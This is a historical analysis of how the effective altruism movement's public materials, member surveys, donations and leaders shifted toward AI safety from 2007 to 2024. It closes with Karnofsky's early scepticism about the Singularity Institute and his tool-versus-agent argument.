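Whether both accounts can be true depends largely on what he meant when he said that the thought of helping unknown future people initially left him cold. He may have meant 2009, when he was starting Giving What We Can, or he may have been describing his feelings rather than his judgement. His remark about where his energy went is accurate, since he spent those years writing columns and a book that were mostly about poverty.

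Distinguishing longtermism from existential risk would make most of what he wrote in 2012 defensible, but not the reply about meat, which makes sense only if the far future matters a great deal.

In 2012 he was asking for money on forums where many readers cared about existential risk, so he had reason to play up his members' interest in it, and in 2022 he had reason to present himself as a slow convert. Allowing for both motives, it seems most likely that he found the reasoning persuasive by 2012, was less sure what followed from it, and changed his own work years later. His 2022 statements could all be true, but someone who read only those would guess that he had been much more sceptical in 2012 than he was.

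His replies in November 2012 were about existential risk in general, not AI in particular. AI appears by name in the Centre's work around the end of 2013, when people from the Centre and the Future of Humanity Institute were meeting British officials and writing policy briefs on unprecedented risks from new technologies, including AI. At about the same time, one of the Centre's founders told potential donors on LessWrong that giving to the Centre would also help reduce existential risk, because many of the people it attracted would go on to support or work for the Institute or MIRI. Press coverage of Giving What We Can had led to the meetings with officials. This is very close to the use of poverty work that Gleiberman describes, though people from the Centre were explaining it on a public forum, and it happened four years after the society's launch.

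## What the movement's websites, handbooks and events said

The early figures wrote about extinction mostly for forum regulars, philosophers and possible donors. Most newcomers first encountered effective altruism elsewhere, such as on a pledge society's website, at a student fair or, later, in a handbook. Gleiberman thinks leaders presented the movement to these people as focused on poverty, while Kulveit remembered the public material mentioning AI, but in less prominent places. Both claims can be checked against old web pages and event notices, though these are easy to misread.

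### How to date an old page

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages, called captures, as they looked on particular days. A capture proves that a text was online by that day, but the text may have gone up months earlier. The capture also doesn't show how many people read the text.

An organisation's current website is a poor substitute for archived copies of its old pages. The earliest entry in 80,000 Hours' index of content tagged "existential risk" is from November 2013, but Gleiberman cites a capture from 1 May 2012 of a page on the 80,000 Hours site about Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Anyone relying on the index would date the organisation's first public interest in extinction a year and a half too late.

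A page's place on a site also matters. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010) discussed the Singularity Institute because GiveWell's followers had asked several times about its work and whether to donate to it. The writer knew about the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and speaking with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. The post was public, and it shows that some of GiveWell's keener readers were already curious about AI. But a donor who came for the list of top charities had no reason to open it.

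Dates on the EA Forum cause the most confusion. The Forum opened on 10 September 2014 but has posts with much earlier dates, including a fable by Bostrom dated May 2005. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site started with posts from a group blog that ran from 2012 to 2014, though the Timelines Wiki puts the blog's launch around 25 June 2013, at an address registered that April. People have also added older essays from elsewhere and kept their original dates. A 2012 date on a Forum post therefore shows when it was written, but not that it was on an effective altruist website at the time.

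The blog's address, effective-altruism.com, is also easy to confuse with effectivealtruism.org, a separate site that the Centre for Effective Altruism maintains, and an archived copy of one is not evidence of what was on the other.

### The pledge and the careers site

Giving What We Can's website was at first only about poverty, as were the group's 2011 pledge and the charities it recommended. In July 2013, Muehlhauser, who was looking for common ground between the movement's causes, still listed the group only under poverty reduction. The view that AI safety arrived late is right about this site.

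In 2011, *new website on careers for optimal philanthropy* introduced 80,000 Hours, newly renamed from High Impact Careers, to LessWrong as an effort to tell the public about "professional philanthropy". The main idea was that someone could do more good as a banker or entrepreneur than as an aid worker. This advice was about raising money and left open where the money should go. One comment asked LessWrong users for criticism because their interests seemed to overlap with the project's.

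Gleiberman writes that existential risk and transhumanism were part of 80,000 Hours' mission from the start. Her source is a 2011 forum post, which is evidence of what somebody involved was thinking but not of what the site offered its visitors. The page from May 2012 is firmer evidence. Its web address places it in a section called "causes", so a student could find Bostrom's institute there without joining a forum or knowing anybody in Oxford. By then, about six months after the full launch, existential risk was public on one of the movement's main websites, though as one entry in a section and not as the site's main message.

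### One student network and four sets of readers

The High Impact Network, or THINK, helped people start effective altruist groups at universities and in cities. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *THINK*, the network launched in August 2012 and reached about a dozen American campuses in its first two years. Its organisers described it to several kinds of readers, and their descriptions are unusually useful for comparing what each kind was told.

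Raymond Arnold announced The High Impact Network (THINK) in a LessWrong post titled *The High Impact Network (THINK)*. He reported about 30 volunteers, 20 groups preparing for the autumn and 30 more under discussion. He wrote that the network had no central cause, but that new technologies could greatly improve lives or "destroy life as we know it". He named the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and GiveWell among those working on the problem. In a footnote, he added that the people THINK wanted to help included animals and quite possibly future beings "of various sorts".

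Other readers got a plainer description of THINK. 80,000 Hours' *Introducing THINK* (October 2012) told people interested in careers that the network's teaching modules covered charity assessment, paths to impact, making science better "and more". *The High Impact Network*, a listing on Idealist, a site for nonprofits, presented THINK as a way to help students choose careers, donations and research topics. The listing's categories included education and civic engagement, but not AI or extinction.

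The shortest version of the movement's message was a script for recruiting students who walked past a table, included in *Ideas for Recruiting Members and Getting Noticed*, an undated guide for THINK organisers. The volunteer asks whether the student wants to make the world a better place, explains that some charities waste money while others improve hundreds of lives with very little, mentions free careers advice and asks for an email address. According to the guide, each volunteer should collect about six names an hour. The script doesn't mention AI or extinction, but the omission is weak evidence because a pitch this short would leave out most topics.

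This is quite close to the pattern Gleiberman describes, in which people who already know the subject hear about existential risk and others hear about charities. But the comments under Arnold's announcement fit that pattern less well. One reader suggested that THINK would attract more people if it removed existential risk and transhumanism from its web page. An organiser agreed about the word "transhumanism", a recent addition, and thought a heading like "The Future of Medicine" would sound less strange. The organiser wrote that the group was very conscious of how much "weird-budget" it had, but that existential risk was important and taking it out "would defeat a lot of the point".

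THINK's organisers openly tried to limit how odd they seemed. They were willing to use gentler words and raise fewer strange topics, but they still kept existential risk on the website, where any newcomer could read about it.

Some people had the opposite worry, that existential risk would be too visible. WeAreNow's post *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* was about what was probably THINK under an earlier name. In a June 2012 comment on it, Sasha Cooper passed on the criticism that LessWrong users greatly outnumbered the other groups and might therefore dominate any such network, scaring off newcomers and members who preferred other causes. Cooper asked whether the organisers had a plan to avoid this. The worry suggests that interest in existential risk extended beyond a few leaders.

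### The Singularity Institute adopts the name

While the general organisations were deciding how much to mention AI, the main AI organisation began describing itself as part of effective altruism. Late in 2012, Muehlhauser, then its director, wrote *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* to answer a question he was often asked. Much of his advice was about building up money, skills and allies. He referred people who wanted to earn money for the cause to 80,000 Hours, suggested that others join a THINK group, and listed 80,000 Hours among the online communities where interest in existential risk was common.

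A high-school senior replied that it was hard to choose between AI and health charities. The student thought health charities had good data and would be less embarrassing at dinner parties, but AI had higher stakes and felt like an "epic adventure". Someone recommended a call with 80,000 Hours. The Institute's circle was therefore sending people who already cared about AI to an effective altruist organisation for advice, the reverse of the funnel Gleiberman describes.

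The Institute changed its name to MIRI early in 2013 and turned from movement-building to research. On 5 June it published an essay by Muehlhauser (2013), *Friendly AI research as effective altruism*, which sketched the case that such research is an especially efficient way to do good. A month later, in *Greetings from the Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) quoted Singer's TED talk and told MIRI's supporters that the organisation had started in 2000 on that premise. He wrote that effective altruists also worked on causes such as poverty, and that the world needed more of them "of all kinds".

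MIRI had a practical reason to adopt this language. The same newsletter asked for donations by 15 August, when an offer to match up to $200,000 expired, and people who wanted to do as much good as possible with their money were an obvious audience. Although the name was new to MIRI in 2013, Muehlhauser's premise was older. Gleiberman cites a 2002 text in which the Institute was already making a case to donors in terms of lives saved or improved per dollar.

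The newsletter also thanked a volunteer, Oliver Habryka, who proofread MIRI's papers and had lectured on its subjects at his high school. Habryka later became one of the movement's leaders and worried about its implicit promises to outsiders. He doesn't seem to have needed causes like bed nets to draw him towards AI.

### The first summit and the four focus areas

More than 60 people attended the first Effective Altruism Summit, held in Oakland, California, from 30 June to 6 July 2013. Leverage Research, the group Bouchard accuses of taking over the movement, organised and hosted it, and also organised the THINK student network. Leverage therefore helped shape how the movement presented itself, but neither the summit nor THINK put AI first.

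Two days after the summit, Muehlhauser posted a description of the movement, as lukeprog (2013), *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. He named eight organisations that had attended or given presentations:

- GiveWell, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, which he classed under poverty
- 80,000 Hours, Leverage and the Center for Applied Rationality, which he classed as "meta" because they trained people or built up the movement
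- an animal group, Effective Animal Activism
- MIRI

MIRI gave a presentation, and Karnofsky gave a keynote. An attendee later recommended the keynote video to people new to effective altruism. AI was on the programme alongside the other causes, which supports Muehlhauser's later claim that the summit took the long-term future seriously. Whether it was a "major theme", as he remembered, is less clear, since one group in eight on the list worked on AI. The groups he named do not include the Future of Humanity Institute.

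The rest of the post became one of the standard introductions to the movement. Muehlhauser wrote it for newcomers and outsiders, and he put the four areas in order of how large and visible they seemed at the time:

1. Poverty reduction, with GiveWell, its funding partner Good Ventures, and the two pledge organisations.
2. Meta effective altruism, with 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage.
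3. The far future, with the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI.
4. Animal suffering, with Effective Animal Activism as the only organisation he knew of.

On the far future, he summarised the argument about astronomical numbers of future people, citing Bostrom and Beckstead. He called Bostrom's institute the movement's main centre for research on reducing existential risk, and thought the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk might join it if funded. He described MIRI's work as the research needed to build a friendly AI that could make vast numbers of future people much better off. AI was thus the speciality of one of the two organisations in this third area.

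He also included an objection from Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, people might secure more of it by working on nearer-term goals such as reducing poverty. So a careful newcomer would have learned from one short post that the movement had a far-future wing, that part of this wing worked on AI, and that well-known members doubted the wing's approach.

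This is strong evidence against the claim that the movement kept AI from outsiders in 2013, though some outsiders will only have seen Singer's talk. It also shows why readers cannot tell from a page what its author thinks most important. Muehlhauser ran an AI organisation, and his newsletter that same week called its subject "the future's most important problem". Yet he placed the far future third, because he was ranking the areas by size and visibility rather than importance.

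The post stayed relevant longer than most. In 2022, Max Dalton commented that it was an important piece of the movement's history, but he was unsure how canonical it had become. Another commenter, Dony Christie, thought it had made these four areas look like the only ones, and had often seen people refer to "the four cause areas of EA". After 2013, people who repeated that phrase were usually telling newcomers about the far future as well, even if they didn't mention AI.

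### Events and the new Forum in 2014

In July 2014, All Souls College in Oxford held an academic conference on effective altruism. Vallinder's *Good Done Right* lists six of its speakers: Bostrom, Ord, Parfit, the health ethicist Norman Daniels, the development economist Rachel Glennerster and Thomas Pogge, a philosopher known for his work on global poverty. The organisers were evidently willing to include Bostrom alongside people who worked on poverty.

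The second summit followed in August. In *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), Ben Landau-Taylor told LessWrong readers that rationality and existential risk reduction were part of the movement "more than ever". These readers were the people most likely to welcome this, and a notice for Giving What We Can's members might have been worded differently. But the phrase implies that existential risk had been a smaller part of the movement before, which fits a gradual change better than a sudden turn or a priority fixed from the beginning.

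By then the Centre was paying closer attention to its audience. A commenter in *open thread 2* on the EA Forum described the Centre's new project, Effective Altruism Outreach, as an effort to build the movement and "steer its public image". Volunteers ran the Forum, which also began cautiously. In *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, its organiser invited people to write "seed materials" to help establish a good culture. According to a comment in *open thread*, Ryan Carey wanted the first month's articles to be carefully chosen and fairly general, to make the site inclusive.

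The Life You Can Save, which asks people to give to poverty charities, introduced its readers to the Forum with a post by Carey, *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*. The introduction promised over a hundred articles on topics "ranging from cosmopolitanism to human extinction". The charity was therefore sending its supporters to a website where they would also read about other causes.

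### Counting the chapters of the first handbook

The Centre published its first handbook in April 2015, the same year as the introductory books by Singer and MacAskill. A handbook for newcomers is useful evidence because its editor had to decide how much room to give each cause. Carey (2015), in *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, collected 24 chapters, most of them reprinted posts and articles. Sorting them by subject, mainly from the contents page, gives this:

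| Subject | Chapters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty and global health | 1, 9, 13, 18, 19, 20, 22 | 7 |
| Animals | 16, 24 | 2 |
| Human extinction | 15 | 1 |
| AI | 23 | 1 |
| All four focus areas | 17 | 1 |
| General reasoning, giving, careers and movement-building | 2–8, 10–12, 14, 21 | 12 |

The poverty chapters cover Singer's drowning child, GiveWell's top charities and why a dollar goes further overseas, and profile GiveWell, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science. Charity Science raised money for the charities it considered most cost-effective, so counting its profile as a poverty chapter in the table is a judgement. The extinction chapter is the essay by Beckstead, Singer and Wage, and the AI chapter is Muehlhauser's profile of MIRI.

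A few other chapters could also be classified differently. Alexander's essay on efficient charity draws its main examples from saving lives in poor countries, and the title of Karnofsky's chapter plays on the idea of a white saviour. Counting both under poverty brings its total to nine chapters. Counting Muehlhauser's "Four focus areas", which Carey reprinted as chapter 17, under extinction and AI brings their combined total to three. On either count, poverty gets about three times as much space, and half or nearly half the book isn't about a particular cause.

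The last part of the handbook profiles seven organisations: four poverty groups, 80,000 Hours, an animal group and MIRI. It does not profile the Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre gave MIRI's director his own chapter, so it is unlikely to have wanted newcomers not to notice AI. But a reader going through in order would reach the drowning child on page 3, extinction on page 88 and the MIRI profile on page 127, just before the end.

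Singer and MacAskill's introduction focuses more on poverty. They name six problems, including extreme poverty, climate change, gender inequality and the risk of war, but not extinction. As the movement's achievements, they cite one and a half million bed nets, over six million children treated for worms and more than $10 million in cash for very poor people. They write that the easiest way to start having an impact is to donate regularly to a GiveWell charity. They never mention AI, and they give existential risk one sentence, saying that chapter 15 argues it "might be the most important cause".

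Their history of the movement traces its ideas to trials of aid programmes, psychological research on biased thinking, and moral arguments by Singer and others. They credit LessWrong with discussing how to correct biases to do more good, but don't mention that its founder had set up an AI institute. The account given to newcomers in 2015 presented this group only as people who studied biases, although Anthis would later count the institute's circle among the movement's four founding communities.

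At least five of the chapters are by people who had worked on the danger from AI, though only the profile of MIRI is about AI. Muehlhauser wrote two of them. Yudkowsky wrote chapter 3, about people's failure to care more when more lives are at stake, and Shulman wrote chapter 11, about scientific research as a career. Katja Grace, who had done research for MIRI, wrote chapter 8, about why people should try to estimate how much good they do. Gleiberman could take this as supporters of AI safety lending their names to a gentler introduction. It could equally mean that they had useful things to say about other subjects, and Carey did not have to include a chapter on each author's favourite cause.

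### AI at the top of the list

In all this material, apart from MIRI's own, AI was at most one cause among several. The general organisations sometimes listed existential risk as a cause and sometimes left it out, but they did not tell newcomers that it came first. This changed at 80,000 Hours in 2016. Gleiberman reports that AI and existential risk have consistently topped its list of the world's most pressing problems since then. The earliest version of the list she cites is a capture from 27 June 2016, titled "What are the world's biggest problems?". She groups AI with other existential risks, so her statement doesn't establish that AI alone ranked first that day. 80,000 Hours also published a reading list on AI safety in 2016 for people who wanted to work on it.

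Unlike the earlier pages, this list is an explicit judgement of importance. Muehlhauser had ordered his areas by size and Carey's chapters were unranked, but 80,000 Hours was now telling people which problems it thought most pressing, on a page meant for anyone choosing a career. From then on, it makes little sense to call the priority hidden, at least for people who came to the movement through that site. In 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and made advanced AI the focus of its strategy.

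A March 2017 version of its career guide presented the ranking as a discovery, under a title about having spent eight years looking for the world's worst problem. Giving What We Can had launched eight years earlier, in 2009. The title fits the story of people who compared causes and changed their minds, but it makes the search sound tidier than it was, since the site already had a page on Bostrom's institute by May 2012. By 2016 the site placed the cause higher than it had before. The list doesn't show whether the site's staff reached that ranking in the spring of 2016 or several years earlier.

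## How many members and how much money AI safety had

When the careers site 80,000 Hours ranked AI and other existential risks highest in 2016, effective altruists who answered surveys still named poverty most often as the top cause. Members took several more years to rank these risks as highly, and donations shifted toward them even more slowly.

The earliest figure on members' views is from November 2012, when MacAskill told LessWrong users that 34% of the 80,000 Hours members surveyed planned to give to reducing existential risk. The survey, from that May, covered 26 people, so 34% was nine people. Sixteen planned to give to global poverty. MacAskill called the investigation preliminary and didn't say how he and his colleagues had chosen the 26. Even a random sample that small would only show that the true share was probably between 19% and 54%.

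Some of the nine may also have been thinking of pandemics or nuclear war, not AI. The figure is decent evidence that a member of 80,000 Hours could care about extinction in 2012 without seeming odd, but it is almost no evidence of how many people in the wider movement cared about it.

### The first survey of the whole movement

Two years later, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed answers from a much bigger sample of 813 people who described themselves, however loosely, as effective altruists. Respondents could tick every cause they supported. Poverty got 579 ticks (71%), AI 332 (41%), other existential risks 301 and animals 296. In total, 441 people (54%) ticked at least one of AI, another existential risk or some other concern about the far future.

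These groups overlap heavily, so adding their totals counts many people twice. One writer added the totals for AI and other existential risks and concluded that almost 78% of effective altruists were interested in global catastrophic risks, which would have put those risks ahead of poverty.

Donations are a better test of commitment than survey answers because donors give up money. In 2013, 77 of the respondents gave to MIRI and 211 gave to the Against Malaria Foundation. MIRI had the fourth-highest number of donors, behind three poverty charities. Among Giving What We Can's members, MIRI came next to last in 2014, though that list ranked charities by the amount of money given, not the number of donors. A writer could use either list to describe "effective altruists" in 2014, and the choice would greatly change how much they seemed to care about AI.

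The survey team had trouble reaching the whole movement. They posted the survey on LessWrong, but it did not appear on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell or The Life You Can Save. At least 288 of the 813 came through the LessWrong link, and 31% of all respondents first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than twice as many as heard of it from a friend.

Gregory Lewis thought this made most of the results uninterpretable. In a comment on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, .impact and Charity Science's post announcing the results, he compared the survey to a study of Christians in Oxford that relied on priests to tell their congregations about it. If the Catholic priest was the keenest, the study would find that Oxford's Christians were overwhelmingly Catholic. Lewis would not have been surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong users by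 5%, or by a factor of three. Collecting more answers in the same way would not have corrected any such bias.

The survey's figures allow a rough check. Support for work on existential risk was 45.5% among people who came through the LessWrong link, 40% among those who came from the movement's Facebook group, and 33.9% among those whom the survey team had contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues mark these differences as statistically significant in a table, but write that LessWrong users were not significantly more likely to support the cause. Excluding everyone who used the LessWrong link lowers combined support across the three groups only slightly, from about 41% to 37%. This can't fully answer Lewis, because LessWrong users also belonged to the Facebook group, and members of Giving What We Can who never saw the survey are still missing.

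A simple count avoids some of the problem. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated at the time that there were between 1,000 and 2,000 effective altruists in the world. If there were 2,000, the 332 people in the survey who supported work on AI made up about 17% of the movement, even if nobody the survey missed did. If Todd was counting the same sort of people as the survey, AI safety was a minority interest in 2014 but too common to call fringe.

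### From a minority to a tie

.impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* asked how high a priority each cause should be, which separated strong supporters from mild ones. Poverty was the top priority for 37%. Research comparing causes came second with only 9.4%, so AI can't have had more. As a first choice, AI was much further behind poverty than the boxes people ticked in 2014 would suggest.

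By 2017 AI safety had more support. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reported that 601 people (41%) put poverty first and 237 (16%) put AI first. The share who thought AI should get no resources at all had fallen from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6%. One reader concluded from a graph in the post that most members now put the long-run future first, but the graph showed near-top priorities. The survey team had added it by accident while hurrying to fix an earlier graph. In the corrected figures, AI and other far-future causes together had 387 first choices, still well short of poverty.

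The way surveyors group causes matters even more in the next two surveys. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, poverty was one option, while people who cared about the long-term future had to choose between AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Combining those four narrowed poverty's lead but didn't remove it. In 2019 respondents also had to choose one broad area, and the largest share, 41%, chose the long-term future. But when the same respondents rated causes separately, poverty came first, climate change second and AI third, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. A writer could therefore cite the 2019 survey as evidence either that longtermism had taken over or that AI was still well behind poverty.

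In 2020, poverty had the highest average rating, with AI and research comparing causes tied behind it. By 2022, AI's average rating had caught up with poverty's. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that, for any two of poverty, AI and biosecurity, a respondent was about equally likely to have rated either one higher. In the latest survey, reported in Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, slightly more respondents rated AI a top priority than rated poverty one, and the two causes tied on average rating.

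The questions changed too often for the percentages below to form a single trend, so each row is best read across.

| Year | People answering | Poverty | AI safety | Where AI stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 26 members of 80,000 Hours | 61% planned to donate | 34% planned to donate to existential risk of any kind | Unclear |
| 2014 | 813 | 71% supported it | 41% supported it | Minority |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 37% put it first | At most 9.4% put it first | Minority |
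| 2017 | About 1,470 | 41% put it first | 16% put it first | Minority, but growing |
| 2018 | 2,455 | Most common top priority | Second | Strong minority |
| 2019 | 1,687 who named a top priority | Most common top priority | Third, behind climate change | Strong minority |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Rated about the same as AI | Rated about the same as poverty | Peer |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | 30% called it a top priority | 35% called it a top priority | Joint leader |

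AI took the lead sooner among more engaged members. In 2022 it already had the highest average rating among people who described themselves as considerably or highly engaged, a little over half of those answering. Of this group, 47% gave their highest rating only to a long-term cause, and 13% only to a nearer-term cause focused on humans. Less engaged members favoured the nearer-term causes, by 31% to 26%. This fits Gleiberman's picture of a core that cares more about AI than other members do, although the gap was public by then. One reader of Elsey and Moss objected that the survey's scale defines engagement mostly by direct work for the movement, so an equally committed person who quietly gives much of their salary to malaria charities may count as less engaged.

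Later surveys may also be skewed towards AI for reasons that have little to do with LessWrong. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism there had already fallen to 20% by 2015. 80,000 Hours now sends many people to the survey, and in 2019 those it had coached were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, after allowing for other differences. Men are more likely than women to put AI first (22.6% against 9.3% in 2018), so the results also depend on how many of the respondents are men. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which drew on a different sample of active effective altruists, reported that they were lukewarm about longtermism and rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A critic replied that people may call a small cause "promising" because it has room to grow, even if they think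 a bigger one deserves more money.

Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating rose while agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly. Some members may now worry about AI mainly because of the risk to people already alive. But they are probably not yet typical, since people who rated AI highly still wanted to give long-term causes almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources as other people did.

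### Whether members changed their minds or left

Many effective altruists believe that people join because of poverty and come to prioritize AI later. Hurford and Barnett (2017) tested this in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* by matching the answers of 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level. For poverty, 9 raised it and only 17 lowered it, so many of the 36 must have raised AI without lowering poverty. Poverty lost more support as a first choice, with 35 people moving it out of first place and 11 moving it in.

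The same 184 people answered both times, so some members changed their minds, and people leaving the movement can't explain these changes. But 184 is a small part of the 2,352 who answered in 2015, and anyone who had left over AI by 2017 was unlikely to be among them. The net gain of 29 therefore probably makes AI look more persuasive to the average member of 2015 than it was.

Hurford and Barnett also compared people by when they had first heard of effective altruism. About half of those who had heard of it by 2013 considered AI a top or near-top priority, and support was lower among those who came later. This is much weaker evidence of persuasion, because early members might have been keener on AI from the beginning, as one would expect if many of them came from LessWrong, or those who disliked AI might have left. If time in the movement steadily drew people away from fighting poverty,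 newcomers should have been keener on it than older members in both surveys, but in the 2015 survey they were less keen.

In 2019 the surveyors asked people whether they had changed cause, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said they had. Rethink Charity found that 57% of those who switched had moved away from poverty, and a little over half had moved towards the long-term future. Among those who chose the long-term future as their one broad area, 55% had started with a different cause, compared with 16% of those who chose poverty. These answers depend on people's memories, and only people who had stayed in effective altruism could give them. Even so, a difference this large would be unlikely if nobody was being persuaded.

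There is also evidence that people left. In the 2019 survey, differing views about causes were the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in effective altruism. People may have left more recently too. The movement grew steadily until 2022, when the collapse of FTX badly damaged it, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 survey, but only about 1,850 did in the 2024 survey. If the missing people cared more about poverty than the rest did, AI's share would have risen without anyone changing their mind. But the number may also have fallen just because fewer people bothered to take the survey.

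The people joining had also changed. In 2015, members leaned towards nearer-term causes regardless of how long they had been involved. By 2020, even first-year members were much more favourable to the long-term future than first-year members had been in 2015. New members who already cared about AI would raise AI's share of support even if nobody was persuaded after joining.

Persuasion, departure and recruitment probably all shifted the membership towards AI, and persuasion is the best documented of the three. Maxwell argues that this shift is evidence that AI deserves attention, but only members who compared causes and changed their minds can support that argument. The matched surveys show that some members did this, but not that they account for most of the shift.

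### Where the money went

Early donations favored global development more heavily than early opinions did. By March 2012, Giving What We Can had moved $1.7 million to development charities that it or GiveWell recommended, and its members had pledged a further $68 million. The sums for AI safety were smaller, and MIRI's summer 2013 appeal centered on an offer to match up to $200,000 in donations. One appeal doesn't show MIRI's income for the whole year, and some pledges will have lapsed, but charities had already received the $1.7 million.

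Members still gave mainly to poverty charities in 2015 and 2016. McCormick reports that the Against Malaria Foundation received the most from survey respondents in both years, while far-future organisations received less than any other cause area. Among those who donated, 10.9% of men and 1.6% of women gave to the far future. AI's share of members' donations was smaller than its share of their support. The survey listed only two far-future organisations, which may explain part of the gap. It may also be that people who put AI first were often working on it, or training to, and had less to give.

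Then one couple's donations began to outweigh those of all the small donors combined. The effective altruists in .impact's 2015 survey had given about $6.8 million across all causes in the previous year. In 2017 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit alone, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. About two years earlier they had given $1 million to another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, to reduce the risks from AI. Gleiberman dates Open Philanthropy's choice of AI safety as a priority area to 2016, so the movement began putting substantial money into AI in roughly 2016 and 2017, when only about one member in six ranked it as their top cause.

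People could disagree about whether all of the $30 million grant to OpenAI should count as AI safety spending. OpenAI then presented itself as a lab focused on safety, but it was also trying to build very capable AI, and people who now think it made the AI race worse might leave the grant out. Without it, the funder's early spending on AI would be much smaller.

Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 60% of the movement's money in 2021, still gave more to global health than to any other cause between January 2021 and about the middle of 2022. AI came second, and the gap was smaller than in the funder's total giving since 2012. Criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare came next, and neither is mainly about the far future. People who said in 2022 that effective altruism had become "just longtermism" were therefore wrong about where most of the money went, even if they were right about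 what its leaders were promoting.

By late 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz had given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in their 2025 financial year, and Forbes India reports that global health had received the largest share. Because that share is cumulative, AI could have received the most in a recent year without leading overall. The total also leaves out Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. That stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, and the couple had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. If they spent it on AI safety, the gap with global health could narrow quickly.

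Smaller funds sometimes divided their money very differently from the movement as a whole. In its first round, the EA Grants programme gave about sixteen times as much to long-term projects as to poverty and animal projects combined. Someone seeking money to start a project within the movement could reasonably have concluded that the long-term future came first, even though most of the movement's money was still going to other causes.

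In a supplementary survey of about 600 members in December 2023 and January 2024, Elsey and Moss found that the average respondent would give 29.7% of the movement's money to global health, 23.2% to AI and 16% to other existential risks. In 2019, the movement had been spending a larger share on global health and a smaller share on AI than these respondents wanted, while its leaders had wanted a considerably larger share for AI.

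## How leaders and the main funder came to put AI first

Leaders moved towards AI sooner than most members did, but the leader who directed the most money, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, started out as a sceptic. His change of mind is the best documented in the movement's history because he published his views on AI as he went along. Readers can compare what he thought in 2010, 2012 and 2014 with what he remembered in 2016.

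### What a founder of GiveWell heard in 2007

In 2007, the year GiveWell began, Karnofsky met several people who would later become part of effective altruism, including Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar. According to his long account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), they pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does the most good, and told him that AI was a particularly important part of that risk.

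He enjoyed the subject and accepted a good deal of what they said. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible to him, and he saw no particular reason to assume its goals would match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the Singularity Institute's ideas, so he looked at who else believed them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He took this to mean the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. He also doubted the judgement of the Institute's staff, because they seemed to think they might build such an AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

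His writing at the time fits this memory. In his June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog about the Singularity Summit, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He also wrote that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Nick Beckstead argued with him in the comments about "Pascal's mugging", a name for arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to oblige someone to hand over their money. Beckstead compared preventing extinction to voting. In some American states, a single vote has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and people don't think voting is foolish. A one in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1% reduces the risk by one in a billion on average. With about seven billion people alive, that would save an average of seven lives,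 not counting future people. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve this.

Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him if he trusted them, and that he would pay to prevent a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no idea how likely the Institute was to succeed, only a feeling that success was very unlikely, and he didn't think a huge possible benefit should make up for that. Beckstead answered that people can be confident a probability is above some low threshold even when they can't estimate it exactly. Karnofsky did not feel able to name even a threshold.

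### The 2012 critique

Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute. People had asked GiveWell to evaluate it many times. Until GiveWell Labs launched, GiveWell could reply that AI was outside its scope.

His first main objection was that even a "friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the Institute built one, had a seemingly airtight argument for its safety, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check that argument, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He thought the programmers might choose the wrong goals, make mistakes in writing down the right ones, or give the AI a faulty picture of the world, and they would have no chance to test the theory first.

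He also thought the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". For example, Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default, because nearly all software did. He thought a very capable tool could even help people solve the problem of building a safe agent.

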